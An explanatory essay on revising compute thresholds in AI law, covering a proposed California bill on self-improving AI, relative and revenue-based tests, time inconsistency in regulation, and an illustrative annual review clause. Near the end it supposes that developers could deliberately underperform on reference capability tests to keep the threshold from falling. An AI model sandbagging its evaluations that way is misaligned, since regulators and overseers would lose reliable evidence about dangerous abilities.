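A proposed California law would allow much faster revision. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power the largest developers devote to AI that builds more capable AI, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them.

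Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, instead reports that the office could set limits only after certain findings, for example that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

Under the first account, a cap always exists and officials must keep it up to date, so the old cap would stay in force if they did nothing. Under the second, developers would have no cap until somebody made a formal finding, which companies could dispute.

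Changing a number every quarter could work for a cap on a share of compute, because a company can move chips between projects fairly quickly. It would work much less well for a threshold based on total training compute, because the threshold could change three times during a nine-month training run.

The quarterly schedule also depends on good monthly data. The office would be setting limits on research it can't observe directly, using figures from the companies it regulates. The independent evaluators may therefore matter more than the frequency of the reviews. Becker said the cost of those evaluators was still undecided.

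### Following the frontier or the company

Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest model, for example as one tenth of its training compute. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year to be within a factor of ten of the largest, so the workload would stay manageable. But to calculate the threshold, a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors used. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If another company had secretly used 2 × 10^27, the correct threshold would be 2 × 10^26, four times higher. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures confidentially and announcing one threshold for the year.

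The more serious problem is that a threshold set relative to the frontier stops covering old dangers as the frontier advances. If a 2026 model can help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable 2029 model can too, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. So a relative threshold suits a government that wants early warning of new abilities, but not one that wants to limit access to abilities it already knows are dangerous.

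Some of these problems go away if the rule applies to companies rather than models, one option Epoch AI's essay suggests. A company knows its revenue, which accountants already check and which doesn't depend on how the company counts operations. But revenue can miss a company that does research without selling much. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had no product when investors valued it at about $32 billion in 2025. Research spending would catch such a company, though accountants have more freedom in deciding what counts as research. Becker's bill seems to use a ranking, since he said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest. Such a ranking always covers five companies, however many are dangerous.

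Lawmakers can combine these tests by requiring a model to meet both or just one, and the choice makes a big difference to coverage. Suppose a compute test misses 30% of the dangerous models, a spending test misses 10%, and the misses are unrelated. A law that requires a model to meet both tests covers 63% of the dangerous models (0.7 × 0.9). A law that accepts either covers 97% (1 − 0.3 × 0.1), but it also covers more harmless ones. California's strictest duties apply only when a company meets both a compute test and a revenue test, so the law loses coverage as soon as either test goes out of date. The EU uses a form of the either-test approach, because the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute line.

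### Writing down the reason

The easiest improvement is to publish why officials chose a number and which alternatives they rejected. If American agencies had done this for the one-in-a-million cancer risk, the toxicologist who telephoned them about it would have found an answer on file.

A published reason also lets outsiders challenge a threshold. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles in the air at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although most of its scientific advisers wanted 13 or 14. The agency had to explain its decision, and in 2009 a federal court found the explanation inadequate and told the EPA to reconsider. In 2012 the EPA cut the limit to 12. Nobody could bring a similar case against the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order, because the order gave no reason for the figure and the law set no standard for the figure to meet.

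### The case for leaving numbers alone

Companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them. A training run can take most of a year, and the largest data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If a threshold changes after a company has trained a model, the company can't easily make the model smaller in response.

Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to lobby for a weaker rule. They can afford to send people to every review, whereas public-interest groups may manage one large review but not one every quarter.

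A deeper argument comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. They imagine a flood plain where people shouldn't build houses. The government announces that it won't build dams there, but people expect that if enough of them build anyway, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build houses, and the government builds the dams. At each step the government does what seems best, and the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this time inconsistency.

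AI regulators could face the same problem. Suppose a law delays the release of any large model whose developer skipped certain precautions during training. The precautions cost $50 million and the delay costs the developer $200 million. If the developer thinks there is a chance p that the regulator will waive the delay, skipping the precautions has an expected cost of

(1 − p) × $200 million

That is less than $50 million if p is above 75%. Once the model exists, the regulator will have reasons to be lenient, because customers are waiting, a foreign competitor may be about to release something similar, and the money is already spent. A developer that foresees this will skip the precautions. A fixed line that the regulator can't waive removes the temptation, even if the line isn't in quite the right place. AI companies' policies are some evidence for this, since several promises to stop got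 weaker as competition increased.

These are good arguments against letting officials change a number whenever they like, but much weaker ones against revising it by a known procedure. The merger threshold changes every year, and hardly anyone complains about uncertainty, because companies know the formula and the date. Kydland and Prescott object to decisions that officials can reopen after people have acted on them. They suggest that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay, so that officials can't change a rule to deal with the case in front of them.

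But if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls a hundredfold during a two-year delay. Nine months' notice would limit the fall to five- to sixfold, and would still let developers finish almost any training run they had already started under the old threshold.

When a number is hard to change, lobbying shifts to when the legislature writes the law. California's legislators, for example, dropped the Attorney General's power to update the definition while answering opponents' concerns. The ozone limits suggest that regular reviews don't have to weaken a rule if the law fixes the rule's purpose and outsiders can enforce the review schedule. But the EPA could draw on decades of health research, while the evidence about which AI models are dangerous is new and often comes from their developers.

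As in the European case, predictability matters mainly when a threshold is lowered. The public bears the risk when one is raised, so evidence about danger then matters more than advance notice.

### An example of a review clause

No legislature has adopted the illustrative clause below, and its figures are examples rather than recommendations. The clause assumes that the threshold is meant to track a fixed set of dangerous abilities.

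> 1. **Purpose.** The compute threshold identifies models that may have an ability on the reference list, so that developers test them before release.
> 2. **Evidence.** By 1 January each year, every developer with annual revenue or annual research spending above $500 million shall report each model it trained in the past year, including models below the threshold. The report shall give each model's training compute, counted by the department's method, and its results on the reference tests.
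> 3. **Date.** By 1 April, the department shall publish a new threshold and counting method, or its reasons for keeping the old ones. A lower threshold takes effect on the following 1 January.
> 4. **Decision-maker.** The director of the department decides after an independent panel has published its advice. The director may raise the threshold only on evidence that the models this would exempt lack the listed abilities.
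> 5. **If nobody acts.** If the director publishes no decision by 1 April, the threshold falls on the following 1 January to the lowest training compute of any reported model with a listed ability, if that is below the current threshold. It cannot fall by more than two-thirds in one year. Any resident may ask a court to order a decision.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 and developers report four models with a listed ability, trained with 2 × 10^26, 9 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. If the director does nothing, the clause would lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25, but the limit on yearly changes stops it at about 3.3 × 10^25, which covers three of the four models. If the next year's reports are similar and the director still does nothing, the threshold then falls to 2 × 10^25. The limit gives developers time to adapt, but it leaves a dangerous kind of model outside the rule for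 an extra year.

Current laws most clearly lack the second paragraph of the clause. A regulator that receives reports only on models above the threshold can't learn that it is missing dangerous ones below it. The clause uses company size to decide who reports and compute to decide which models need testing, so the reports cover models on both sides of the threshold. The clause would still miss a small company with a very capable model.

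The default is deliberately strict because companies that want a higher threshold will usually press for a decision, while the people who would benefit from a lower one may not be organized. If the swaps case is any guide, the director will often act just to stop the threshold from falling automatically. That would still be an improvement, because the director would have to publish reasons that the panel and the courts can examine.

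A state that doesn't want to delegate this much could let the legislature decide and keep the same default. The threshold would then fall unless legislators voted to stop it.

The clause has its own weaknesses. Developers could hold back effort on the reference tests to keep the threshold from falling, so the panel would need to run some tests itself. The reference tests will also go out of date, as METR's did, and somebody has to choose a pass mark for each one.
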